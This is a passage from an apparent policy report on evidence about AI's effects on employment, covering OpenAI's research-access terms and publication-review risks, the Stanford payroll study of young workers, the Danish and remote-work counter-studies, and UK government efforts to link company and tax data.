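The data that OpenAI has put online is more useful to outsiders. In October 2026 the company released figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries, described in its *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026). Researchers can download the data, follow changes over time, match the figures to other economic statistics and publish the results without asking OpenAI. In November OpenAI released *Work at the Frontier*, a study of freelancers written with the freelance marketplace Upwork. It found that demand for freelance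 work was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

All this is evidence against the broadest accusation, that OpenAI will not discuss job losses at all. It does not rule out the narrower accusation of selective publication, because a list of published papers cannot show what the company left unpublished.

### The Economic Research Exchange

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange, a programme that pays outside researchers to study AI's economic effects with the company's data, and promised "credible, independent evidence" (OpenAI, 2026). A call for proposals issued the same day gives the detailed terms (OpenAI, 2026).

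Each project gets a one-time grant of $25,000, plus $7,500 a month for a research assistant. A six-month project would receive $70,000 and a year-long one $115,000. For an economist at a well-funded university, the data is probably worth more than the money. Researchers see approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement, but OpenAI will not provide conversations under any circumstances. The visiting researcher or the assistant must do the hands-on analysis, because OpenAI's economists will not run custom queries for them.

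In the call, OpenAI invites studies of which occupations are losing work to AI, who fails to benefit from it, and whether it concentrates markets and weakens suppliers' bargaining power. It also encourages study designs that can establish cause and effect. OpenAI probably would not have asked these questions if it wanted only flattering papers, but it chooses among the proposals partly by how well they fit its priorities.

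Researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share intermediate findings with OpenAI's economists and submit anything meant for the public to an agreed review process. The review's stated purposes are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are fairly easy to defend. For example, a table with very few people in one cell could identify a user, and OpenAI may know that a sudden jump in the data came from a product change rather than the economy. "Appropriate context" is much vaguer and could mean adding a missing caveat or softening a conclusion until the company is comfortable with it.

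The call sets no deadline for the review and does not specify who prevails if the researcher and OpenAI disagree. It requires only one written output, which may be a memo, so a project could meet its obligations without producing anything public. OpenAI describes all these terms as preliminary, and the final contracts may be more precise. Economists considering the programme would do well to check first for a deadline and a right to publish over the company's objection.

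OpenAI announced the first group on 5 August. Its online list of collaborators has 19 people on 14 projects. They include Edward Miguel of the University of California, Berkeley, Antonin Bergeaud of the business school HEC Paris, and Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, who had already studied chatbots and pay in Denmark. Several of the 19 are established economists who can publish well without OpenAI's help, so they have some power to resist an unreasonable edit.

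As of 20 November 2026, the list included no results from the Exchange. This is not suspicious, because the shortest projects run for two to six months, the others run for up to a year, and none could start its analysis until the researchers had signed contracts and obtained approval for the data.

OpenAI funds other outside research on different terms. Later in August it awarded $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models, to 14 projects, many of them at think tanks. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists studies of tax, employment benefits and how Europe might share the gains from AI, with results due in 2027. The company says it wants recipients to challenge its ideas. It has less influence over these projects because they do not depend on its usage data, but a think tank that hopes for a second grant may still be careful about challenging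 the company, as may a campaign group that remembers OpenAI's subpoenas to its non-profit critics.

OpenAI has committed a far larger sum, more than $250 million through 2027, to scientific research in general. Axios points out in *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* that the free accounts under this commitment are for mathematicians and scientists using AI, and do not give people who study AI itself the access to models and training data they have asked for.

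### How publication review can bias a body of evidence

The papers that a review process releases may all be accurate and still mislead as a group. For example, twenty teams might each use a lab's data to test whether companies that adopt its model hire fewer junior staff than similar companies that do not. Ten might find no difference, five that hiring falls by 4%, and five that it falls by 8%. The lab could then publish all ten studies that found no difference and withhold six of the others, including all five that found an 8% fall.

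| Result | Studies completed | Studies published |
|---|---|---|
| No change in junior hiring | 10 | 10 |
| Hiring falls by 4% | 5 | 4 |
| Hiring falls by 8% | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 14 |
| Share that find a fall | 50% | 29% |
| Average change | −3.0% | −1.1% |

An official who reads all fourteen papers will conclude that most studies find no effect and that the average fall is about 1%. The average across all twenty is nearly three times as large. Reading the papers more carefully will not help, because they contain no mistakes. Researchers often pool results statistically to get a more precise estimate, but doing that here would only make the official more confident in the wrong average.

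It does not matter much whether the twenty studies differ because AI affects some industries more than others or because the effect is the same everywhere and the results vary by chance. If the differences are due to chance, the errors would roughly cancel out if everyone published, but withholding the results at one end prevents this.

Unfavourable research can go unpublished without anyone suppressing it. A reviewer who welcomes good news may approve a favourable paper in a week but request three more checks on an unfavourable one. Each request may be sensible, but the paper may then appear too late to matter, or never, if the author runs out of time or money. Researchers who expect this scrutiny can also propose a safer question from the start, which rules about publication would not prevent.

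### Does industry funding change findings?

Medicine has the best evidence of selective publication, because drug companies must show regulators trials that they might prefer not to publish. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared 74 trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with what had appeared in journals. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner's team thought conveyed a positive result, and three were published as plainly unfavourable.

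A doctor reading the journals would therefore have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. Turner's team could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the papers or journals had rejected them, so the study measures the total bias but not how much came from each.

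The pattern extends beyond antidepressants. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Standard checks of study quality did not explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect companies testing products they expect to succeed, but officials still cannot remove sponsorship bias by discarding badly designed studies.

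Tobacco research gives a starker example. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews. Of the 39 that found passive smoking harmless, 29 had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. The reviews covered largely the same published research, so their conclusions differed because of how the reviewers selected and interpreted it.

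Research on AI has nothing this conclusive. The closest studies look at which topics companies investigate. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss and colleagues identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. They compared the output of five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, with that of six US universities. Company research increasingly focused on the stage before release, such as aligning and testing models, and less on problems after release, such as bias. The companies were therefore giving less attention to harm that appears only once people use a product, although they are best placed to see it. This does not prove that commercial interests drove the choice, because companies may simply be better at studying models than at studying society.

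Research on social media shows a similar pattern. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that about half of the papers they examined from leading journals had disclosable ties to industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of these ties were not disclosed. Papers with such ties were less likely to focus on the effects of a platform's large-scale features. This is again a correlation, and researchers interested in other subjects may be more likely to work with companies.

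So it is reasonable to expect some bias in company-funded AI research, but nobody can yet measure how much. Turner's team could count the missing trials because the FDA had the full list. No government has a similar list of studies that AI labs have started, and the 27% figure from medicine may be much too high or too low for labour economics. A drug company usually wants one particular result from a trial, but it is less clear which finding about jobs would best suit OpenAI or Anthropic.

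### What would be lost without company support

Many of the studies would never happen if researchers responded to these concerns by refusing the money, because nobody but OpenAI has records of what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI says that a billion people use it. Without the Exchange, those 14 teams might have done other good work, but probably not on this subject.

Biased evidence can also be better than none, provided the reader knows the direction of the bias. In the example of the twenty studies, the published average of −1.1% was wrong, but it correctly showed that junior hiring had fallen. If the official also knew that the lab preferred good news, the sensible response would be to treat 1.1% as the likely minimum decline and look harder at young workers. The greater danger is treating the published papers as complete.

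Using a company's data is also different from taking its money. The figures OpenAI put online in October come with no grant or review. They cover only consumer use and group it into broad activities, so nobody can connect them to a particular worker's pay. Researchers studying individual careers still need closer access, and OpenAI is entitled to check that they protect its users. It is difficult to allow that check without also letting the company choose the conclusions.

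### Safeguards

Pre-registration is the easiest safeguard to adopt. Before seeing the data, researchers lodge a dated public record of the question they will ask and how they will answer it. Anyone can then see if the study never appears or if the researchers change the main measure halfway through. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After registration became standard, only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed in those years, but such a large drop suggests that researchers had previously had too much freedom to pick their results after the fact. Because a government paid for these trials, company money was not the only source of the problem.

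The Exchange could adopt pre-registration with very little effort. Its call for proposals already includes a "design lock", the point at which researchers fix their design, before they receive the data. OpenAI would only have to let them publish the design on that day. Pre-registration cannot force anyone to publish results, but it lets outsiders see when the results of a registered study are missing.

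A time limit on review stops a sponsor from blocking publication indefinitely. The sponsor has a fixed period to raise objections, after which the researcher may publish even if the sponsor disagrees. Many universities insist on such a clause in contracts with companies, often with a limit of 30 to 60 days. The case of Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, shows why. The maker of a leading thyroid drug paid her to compare it with cheaper versions, under a contract that let the company veto publication. She found the drugs equivalent. She withdrew her article in 1995, shortly before a medical journal was due to print it, and it appeared only in 1997. A 60-day limit would have spared patients and insurers years of paying extra for the drug without good reason.

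A time limit needs an exception for privacy, since nobody can take back personal data once it is public. The exception should be narrow. For instance, OpenAI could require a researcher to merge two small groups in a table, but not to delete the finding that the table supports. If OpenAI and the researcher disagree about whether a privacy objection is genuine, an outside expert could decide.

A company can also let an independent custodian control access to its data. Unlike the other two measures, this affects who gets the data. Since 2014 the drug and device maker Johnson & Johnson has let a group at Yale University, the YODA Project, decide which researchers may use data from its clinical trials. The company still supplies the data, but it cannot turn down a researcher because it dislikes the question. This is the most thorough of the three safeguards and the hardest to arrange for a chatbot.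 The records of a finished drug trial are fixed, but usage data grows every day, reveals a good deal about the business and makes sense only to someone who knows how the product has changed. A custodian would need a permanent technical staff, and the company could stop cooperating unless a law or a long contract prevented it.

Facebook's owner, Meta, tried a partial version for studies of the 2020 US election. The outside academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' contents. Meta could object only on privacy or legal grounds. But Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission" in the journal Science in 2023. He thought the research was sound, but Meta's staff had handled the raw data, and the outside academics depended on them to learn what they could ask.

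The Exchange improves on that project by having its researchers do the analysis themselves, but its published terms are weaker because they do not give the researchers the final say. OpenAI also created a safeguard, perhaps unintentionally, by naming all 14 teams publicly. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to count how many of them have published.

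## University studies of young workers' jobs

University economists have turned to payroll files, tax registers, CVs and household surveys to study whether AI is reducing employment, because the labs' usage data cannot show this. In the best-known study, Stanford economists showed that employment of young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen well behind employment of people the same age in other occupations. Other teams have seen a similar pattern, including in Denmark, but disagree about how much of it AI caused.

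### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms that employ more than 26 million workers in total. It includes only firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm joining or leaving ADP is not mistaken for mass hiring or firing. This leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

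The records show each worker's age and usually a job title, which ADP converts into a standard occupation. About 30% of titles are missing, and the economists fill the gaps using the same worker's records from other months where they can. They rank the occupations by exposure to AI, mainly using the scores from Eloundou and colleagues that Anthropic's economists also used, and divide them into five groups.

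They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in those same exposed occupations rose by about 10%. This contrast is the study's most suggestive finding, because a slump in demand for software, for example, should hurt a 40-year-old programmer as well as a 23-year-old one.

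Young workers' employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. They left or lost exposed jobs less often than before. Base pay hardly diverged, although the ADP figures leave out bonuses and shares. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks over to Claude, which the economists identified using the Anthropic Economic Index.

### What a 19% gap means

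The headline figure in August 2026 was that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed jobs was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. This relative gap is easy to mistake for a rate of job loss.

Suppose both kinds of job start at 100. Exposed jobs fall to 90 and the others rise to 111. If exposed jobs had kept pace, they would also stand at 111, and 90 is about 19% less than 111 (1 − 90/111 = 0.19). But exposed jobs have fallen by only 10%. Very different histories can produce the same gap:

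| Exposed jobs (from 100) | Less exposed jobs (from 100) | Gap | Change in exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 100 | 19% | −19% |
| 90 | 111 | 19% | −10% |
| 100 | 123 | 19% | None |

The real figures are close to the middle row. In November 2022, about 57% of the young workers in the sample were in the two most exposed groups. Out of every 1,000 young workers, about 570 had exposed jobs and 430 had other jobs. The number in exposed jobs then fell by about 63 and the number in other jobs rose by about 43, so total employment for the age group fell by about 20, or 2%.

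The gap can also count the same person twice. If there are 100 jobs in each group and five people take a less exposed job because the exposed one they wanted is no longer available, exposed jobs fall to 95 and less exposed jobs rise to 105. The gap is then almost 10%, although all five people are working. They may still be worse off, for instance if the new job pays less or offers little chance of advancement, but a retraining scheme for the unemployed would not help them.

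The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* describes the gap as a fall in its headline, though the article gives the 11% and 10% figures correctly. It also compares the 19% with 13% a year earlier, which overstates the change because the economists calculated the 13% by a different method. Measured the same way, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

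### How well the gap survives scrutiny

The 13% figure came from the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in August 2025. A later version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) raised it to 16% with two more months of data. Both figures control for firm-level shocks, meaning anything that makes a whole firm grow or shrink. If a software company loses its biggest client and stops all hiring, it will soon employ fewer young programmers, and a simple comparison of occupations would add that loss to the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI. The study instead compares more and less exposed staff in the same firm in the same month, so a hiring freeze that affects both equally drops out. This method cannot remove a shock that affects only the programmers, such as a decision to send coding work abroad.

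This part of the study has weakened. In 2026 the team improved the way it matches ADP's occupations to exposure scores, filled in missing occupations and ran the firm-level method again. Under the August 2025 rules for including firms, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from 11.7 log points (a unit close to a percentage for small changes) to 5.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated decline for the next fifth grew from 10.5 to 12.8. Under looser rules that include more firms, both declines are statistically significant, but the decline is again smaller for the most exposed jobs. If AI were the whole explanation, one would expect those jobs to show the larger decline.

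Brynjolfsson and colleagues report all this in the 2026 version, where they now lead with the simple gap because it requires no modelling choices. That is a fair reason, but the simple gap also includes everything the firm-level method was meant to remove. The economists acknowledge that the 19% therefore describes what happened and does not estimate how much of it AI caused.

Adjusting for education changes the results most. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but the estimated fall shrinks to 9 points when the economists adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation. Which estimate is better depends on why graduates' jobs have done badly. If AI is good at what colleges teach, such as the formal rules of accounting, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If students who spent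 the pandemic in online classes learned less, employers may have had reason to avoid them regardless of AI. This is hard to settle with the data, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are few similar jobs to compare.

The ADP sample may also exaggerate the national trend. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in ADP's records but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services the two figures are close, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed ones. Part of the difference may come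 from recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights the survey. Some young people may also have found work in small firms, which are rare in the ADP sample.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, asked in October 2025 whether AI had disrupted the labour market as a whole. They used the Current Population Survey, as Anthropic's economists later did, to measure how quickly the mix of occupations was changing. The mix was changing slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet were spreading, but the change had begun before ChatGPT's release, and they saw no discernible disruption. Chandar, one of the Stanford economists, had found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the same survey, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

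These results do not contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and just over half of them started in the more exposed jobs. An 11% fall in that group amounts to about 0.6% of all jobs, which would barely show in a measure of the whole workforce.

The Danish evidence is a more serious challenge. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it. Their latest survey, in late 2024, reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation. The economists could therefore compare people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT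 appeared. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other.

Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's release, earnings and hours had changed no differently for adopters than for non-adopters. Their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The 2025 version of the study had ruled out effects above 1%, according to FlowingData (2025). They also found the Stanford pattern in Denmark, with early-career employment falling in exposed occupations. But it had not fallen more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, although the firms using AI should have cut back first if it were replacing trainees.

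The Danish records end in December 2024, so they miss the period in which the American gap widened further. But this cannot be the main reason the studies disagree, since young workers had already lost ground in both countries by then. The method probably matters more. Even in Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work, so the study compares heavy use with lighter use. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that a firm may stop hiring trainees because it expects to use AI later, and that AI in one firm can reduce employment in another. For example, an advertising agency that doesn't use chatbots might hire fewer copywriters because its clients now write their own text with them. In the Danish comparison, that would count as evidence against an effect of AI.

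### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that economists have mistaken the effect of working from home for that of AI. New staff learn by watching colleagues and asking them questions, and managers find it harder to supervise them remotely. Remote firms therefore have reason to prefer people who already know the job. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both changes. Ranking occupations by their exposure to each gives a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

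The economists used 243 million records of new hires, taken from CVs, and 407 million online job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, AI exposure and suitability for remote work each predicted that junior workers' share of new hires would be about 5 percentage points lower by 2025 in occupations that scored high on that measure than in those that scored low. When the economists analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. As an example of the remote-work effect, about one in every 20 new hires of financial analysts had shifted from junior to senior by 2025, relative to construction carpenters.

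The Stanford team ran the same calculation on ADP's records and got the opposite result. AI exposure still predicted a falling junior share after the team allowed for remote work, while remote work no longer predicted one. Lambert and Schindler had shared their remote-work measure, so that measure is not the cause. But the datasets cover different people, since one draws on online CVs and the other on payrolls. The teams also define "junior" differently, by age in ADP's records and by the seniority of the role in the CV data. Applying both definitions to the same workers would show how much this matters. Until someone does, the contradiction has no good explanation.

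Jobs exposed to either AI or remote work, but not both, are the most informative. Bank tellers, receptionists and bookkeeping clerks are exposed to AI but mostly cannot work from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, among jobs that can't be done from home, young workers' employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher. This is good evidence that remote work doesn't fully explain the slower growth, but there are few such jobs.

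The two causes, remote work and AI, may also be connected. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, by the Harvard economist David Deming, proposes that the pandemic split junior office jobs into routine tasks that machines could take over. If remote work made it easier for firms to use AI, studies that adjust for remote work would understate AI's effect.

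Lambert and Schindler write that their results concern only the relative hiring of junior and senior workers up to 2025 and do not rule out strong effects of AI. The University of Warwick's press release, *New research shows that remote work, not AI*, is much firmer and suggests that worries about AI replacing entry-level roles may be unfounded.

### Timing and the hiring slump

Deming also argues from timing, noting that junior workers' share of hires began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI, according to Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment*. In a follow-up report in February, the Stanford economists conceded that meaningful effects of AI may have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by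 college graduates?* (2026).

Economists disagree about whether jobs exposed to AI were already declining before ChatGPT. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, documented an earlier decline. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found no evidence that exposed occupations were already losing young workers, and warned that the choice of starting date can make jobs appear to decline when they haven't. In a hypothetical case, the pandemic cuts young people's restaurant jobs from 100 to 80 and their office jobs from 100 to 95, and both later return to 100. Measured from the low point, restaurant jobs grow by 25% and office jobs by 5%, so office jobs appear to have fallen 16% relative to restaurant jobs, although both have only recovered.

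The Stanford team used a longer series, starting in 2018, to check whether the decline was just a pandemic boom wearing off. Young workers' employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points in relative terms during the pandemic, returned to its old relative level by November 2022, and has fallen about 17 points further since. If the boom were only wearing off, the decline should have stopped at the old level.

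A weak job market is another possible explanation. American firms have been dismissing few people but also hiring few, which hurts those who don't yet have a job. *Class of 2026: A depressed hires rate is a major cause*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to low hiring. Exposed occupations tend to require a degree, so their recruits start later, and a hiring slump reduces the number of workers aged 22 to 25 more in these occupations than in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that need no degree.

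EPI's *Class of 2026: What occupation data show about AI* also observes that unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. But receptionists and clerks without degrees are exposed to AI too, which weakens this argument.

The earliest part of the gap is the hardest to attribute to AI. AI is a more plausible explanation for the gap's growth since mid-2025, because by then interest rates had long since peaked and remote work was no longer new. However, the firm-level estimates did not also grow stronger, which weakens this explanation somewhat.

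### What universities add, and what limits them

None of these studies gives governments a reliable estimate of how many jobs AI has eliminated, but governments have already learned more from the debate between the researchers than from the first result. Two critics, Google economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, proposed that rising interest rates might explain the gap. The Stanford team tested this using data shared by another research group, found that accounting for interest rates made almost no difference, and thanked the two for the suggestion. The team also published an appendix on how its estimates had changed. A labour ministry can follow each step of a public dispute like this one, but it would learn of a disagreement inside OpenAI only if someone leaked it.

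ADP owns the payroll records, and other researchers cannot download them. They can get the code from the team and the totals for each occupation from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which is enough to redraw the charts but not to test a different definition of a young worker. ADP also helps fund the lab and may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information. This right is narrower than OpenAI's, which also covers "appropriate context". But ADP hides the identity of its clients, so the Stanford team cannot find out which firms use AI and repeat the Danish test, which would be the most useful next study.

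Most of these studies also depend on exposure scores, and researchers at AI labs helped to make the most popular ones. *Brief for the Canada House of Commons Study* (2023), an academic submission to legislators, warned that comparing such scores with employment is a poor substitute for direct records of who loses work. The scores also miss young people who never get a first job. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) takes a promising approach to this problem. It scores college subjects by the jobs that earlier graduates took, so a computer science graduate who is still looking for work counts as exposed.

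University research is slow, too. Humlum and Vestergaard's revised paper appeared in March 2026, 15 months after its records end. By then, the chatbots the Danish workers described were several generations old. Officials are reading versions of this paper and of Lambert and Schindler's that have not been peer reviewed.

### Research funding and official statistics

Public funding for American research has become less reliable. In 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of university social science, cancelled more than 1,500 grants, and the White House proposed cutting its budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of that cut in January 2026 and approved $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before. A study that has to follow workers for five years is hard to plan when its grant might be cancelled halfway through, and this risk makes an AI lab's offer of data and money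 more attractive.

Official statistics are also under strain. The October 2025 government shutdown stopped the Current Population Survey for a month, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October, the first gap since the series began in 1948. Two months earlier, President Trump had dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a weak jobs report. The share of households answering the survey has also fallen, from nearly 90% about a decade earlier to below 70% in 2025.

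The survey is still large enough to measure the national unemployment rate, but it was already too small to track customer service staff aged 22 to 25. When the Stanford team tried to repeat its analysis with the survey data, it found mostly noise. This is why economists went to a payroll company for data. Denmark has recorded the occupation, hours and earnings of every employee each month since 2008, and researchers can link those records to a survey. American government payroll data cover most workers and include age and industry, but generally not occupation. If employers added a job title to the wage reports they already file with the states, the United States would have much of the data it lacks.

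### How policymakers have used the studies

Central banks and statistical agencies have mostly responded with their own research. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau looked for the Stanford study's pattern in government employment records and found broadly consistent results by age and industry, with fewer young people entering work exposed to AI. This is probably the most valuable official use of the study so far, because it tests a private company's data against public records.

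Economists in the Federal Reserve system have reached different conclusions. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports that the New York Fed found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in their unemployment. Two authors writing for the St. Louis Fed blamed the business cycle. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in September 2025 that AI might be part of the reason graduates were struggling, but that hiring had slowed more generally. The distinction matters to a central bank because lower interest rates can help with a hiring slump but will not bring back work that firms have automated.

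Reports for governments have generally described the disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts prepared for policymakers and published in February, calls the early evidence mixed. It cites the Danish and American studies that found no overall effect and others that found falling employment for younger workers. It does not include Lambert and Schindler's remote-work argument because their paper is dated May.

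McEntarfer, now at Stanford, co-wrote a policy brief that the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) released in July (Conversable Economist, *The job market for recent college graduates*, 2026). The brief reproduces the ADP charts for software developers and customer service staff. It goes about as far as the evidence supports in concluding that AI has had little effect on total employment so far and may explain part of graduates' difficulties.

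These documents show that officials have access to a fair account of the research, but none of the documents commits a government to anything. A minister could reasonably act before the dispute is over. Help for young people looking for a first job, such as subsidised apprenticeships, would be useful whether AI, remote work or a hiring slump is keeping them out of work, but a tax on automation would make sense only if AI is the main cause.

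## How governments obtain company data

The Stanford economists could measure the fall in the number of young people on company payrolls, but they could not find out which of those companies used AI. Anthropic and OpenAI know a good deal about who uses AI but lack other companies' payroll records. A government that wants to combine such records can ask companies for them or require disclosure by law. The United Kingdom has mostly asked companies to share data voluntarily. The European Union has given researchers a legal way to obtain some company data, and New York State asks about automation on a form that employers must file before large layoffs.

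### The UK AI Economics Institute

The British government launched the AI Economics Institute in June 2026 as a joint research body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (UK government, 2026) gives it the tasks of building and analysing evidence on how AI is changing the economy, which includes finding the data, and developing models and scenarios that connect possible advances in AI to the economy as a whole.

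Its chair is Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics and was once chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. He and Daron Acemoglu argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology has often enriched a small elite when workers lacked the power to claim a share.

The AI Economics Institute's prospectus (2026) lists several questions about structural risk, including whether AI concentrates markets and how it divides income between workers and owners of capital. The Institute works alongside policymakers but does not set policy itself. Treasury officials can ask it questions while they are still preparing a budget, when a university team might not know that officials had questions.

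This closeness also limits the Institute's independence. The science department promotes AI, and Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has described the rate of adoption as the biggest driver of Britain's fiscal health. The Institute plans to publish only "selected analysis", so the government may review its findings before publication. A minister promoting AI adoption would not welcome a paper showing that it had led to job losses, though there is no sign that the Institute has withheld anything.

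### What linked records would show

Johnson calls combining company data with government records the holy grail of economic analysis. The most useful government records come from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which employers report to each time they pay their staff. *A roadmap for developing a new Linked Employer-Employee Data Infrastructure*, from ESCoE, a British research centre for economic statistics, notes that these reports cover almost all employee jobs in the country. Existing British data linking workers to their employers are so limited that policymakers often rely on studies of the United States or continental Europe.

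Imagine 600 similar firms, half of which start using AI heavily in January:

| Firms | Staff under 25 before | Staff under 25 a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 that adopted AI | 10,000 | 9,000 | −10% |
| 300 that did not | 10,000 | 9,400 | −6% |
| All 600 | 20,000 | 18,400 | −8% |

An economist with tax records alone would know only the bottom row, an 8% fall that could have many causes. A lab's records would show which firms had adopted AI but not how many people they employed, so the economist would need both sources to fill in the whole table. The difference of four percentage points, or about 400 jobs, would be a first estimate of AI's effect on employment in the firms that adopted it.

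That estimate would be wrong if the firms that adopted AI had already been shrinking faster than the others. The economist could check this because tax records go back years. Like the Danish study, the comparison would still miss jobs that disappear in one firm because another uses AI. But the Danish economists had to ask workers about their chatbot use, while a lab's business records could show when a firm started using the lab's model and how much it used it.

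Governments can also use tax records to see what happens to people after they leave a job, which neither a lab nor a single employer could find out. If most of the missing young workers were earning similar pay elsewhere within three months, a government would have less reason to worry than if they had stopped appearing in the payroll system.

To link tax records with OpenAI's data, a separate team typically matches the two by company registration number and removes the names, so HMRC does not have to send anyone's tax file to OpenAI. Researchers then analyse the matched records in a secure system, where staff check each table before it leaves. The hard part is obtaining suitable company data. Consumers' ChatGPT accounts do not show who employs them, so the Institute would need records of business accounts, which labs guard most closely. British payroll reports also omit people's occupations,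 so researchers would have to find those elsewhere.

### What the companies have agreed to

The government published a joint statement with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft when it launched the Institute. In it, the companies commit to "close collaboration", and the planned partnerships are meant to help both sides "share insights about AI use and adoption throughout the UK economy", perhaps partly by building on data the labs have already published. The government also promised to set up a working group with the four companies by the end of June.

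"Insights" could mean anything from a slide presentation to a monthly table of AI use by industry. The statement does not specify which data the labs will supply, in how much detail or how often, and it does not mention business accounts. It also does not specify whether the Institute may publish a finding if a lab objects. OpenAI left the same question open in its terms for outside economists. The statement has no end date and no penalties, so any of the four could stop taking part. Amazon, Meta and xAI, which also develop AI models, are not parties to it.

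In a separate agreement, the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), 37 employers, including HSBC, BT and Rolls-Royce, commit to sharing aggregated data on how they use AI. The data may cover how they are redesigning work and supporting staff. A note below the list of names adds that firms "remain in control of what they choose to provide".

These employers are not typical of the economy. Several, such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Oracle, sell AI products, and two are business associations. A company that has adopted AI successfully has more reason to volunteer than one that has quietly closed a call centre. The Institute could learn a lot from these employers about how large firms reorganise work, but could not reliably use their answers to estimate national job losses.

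### Progress by late 2026

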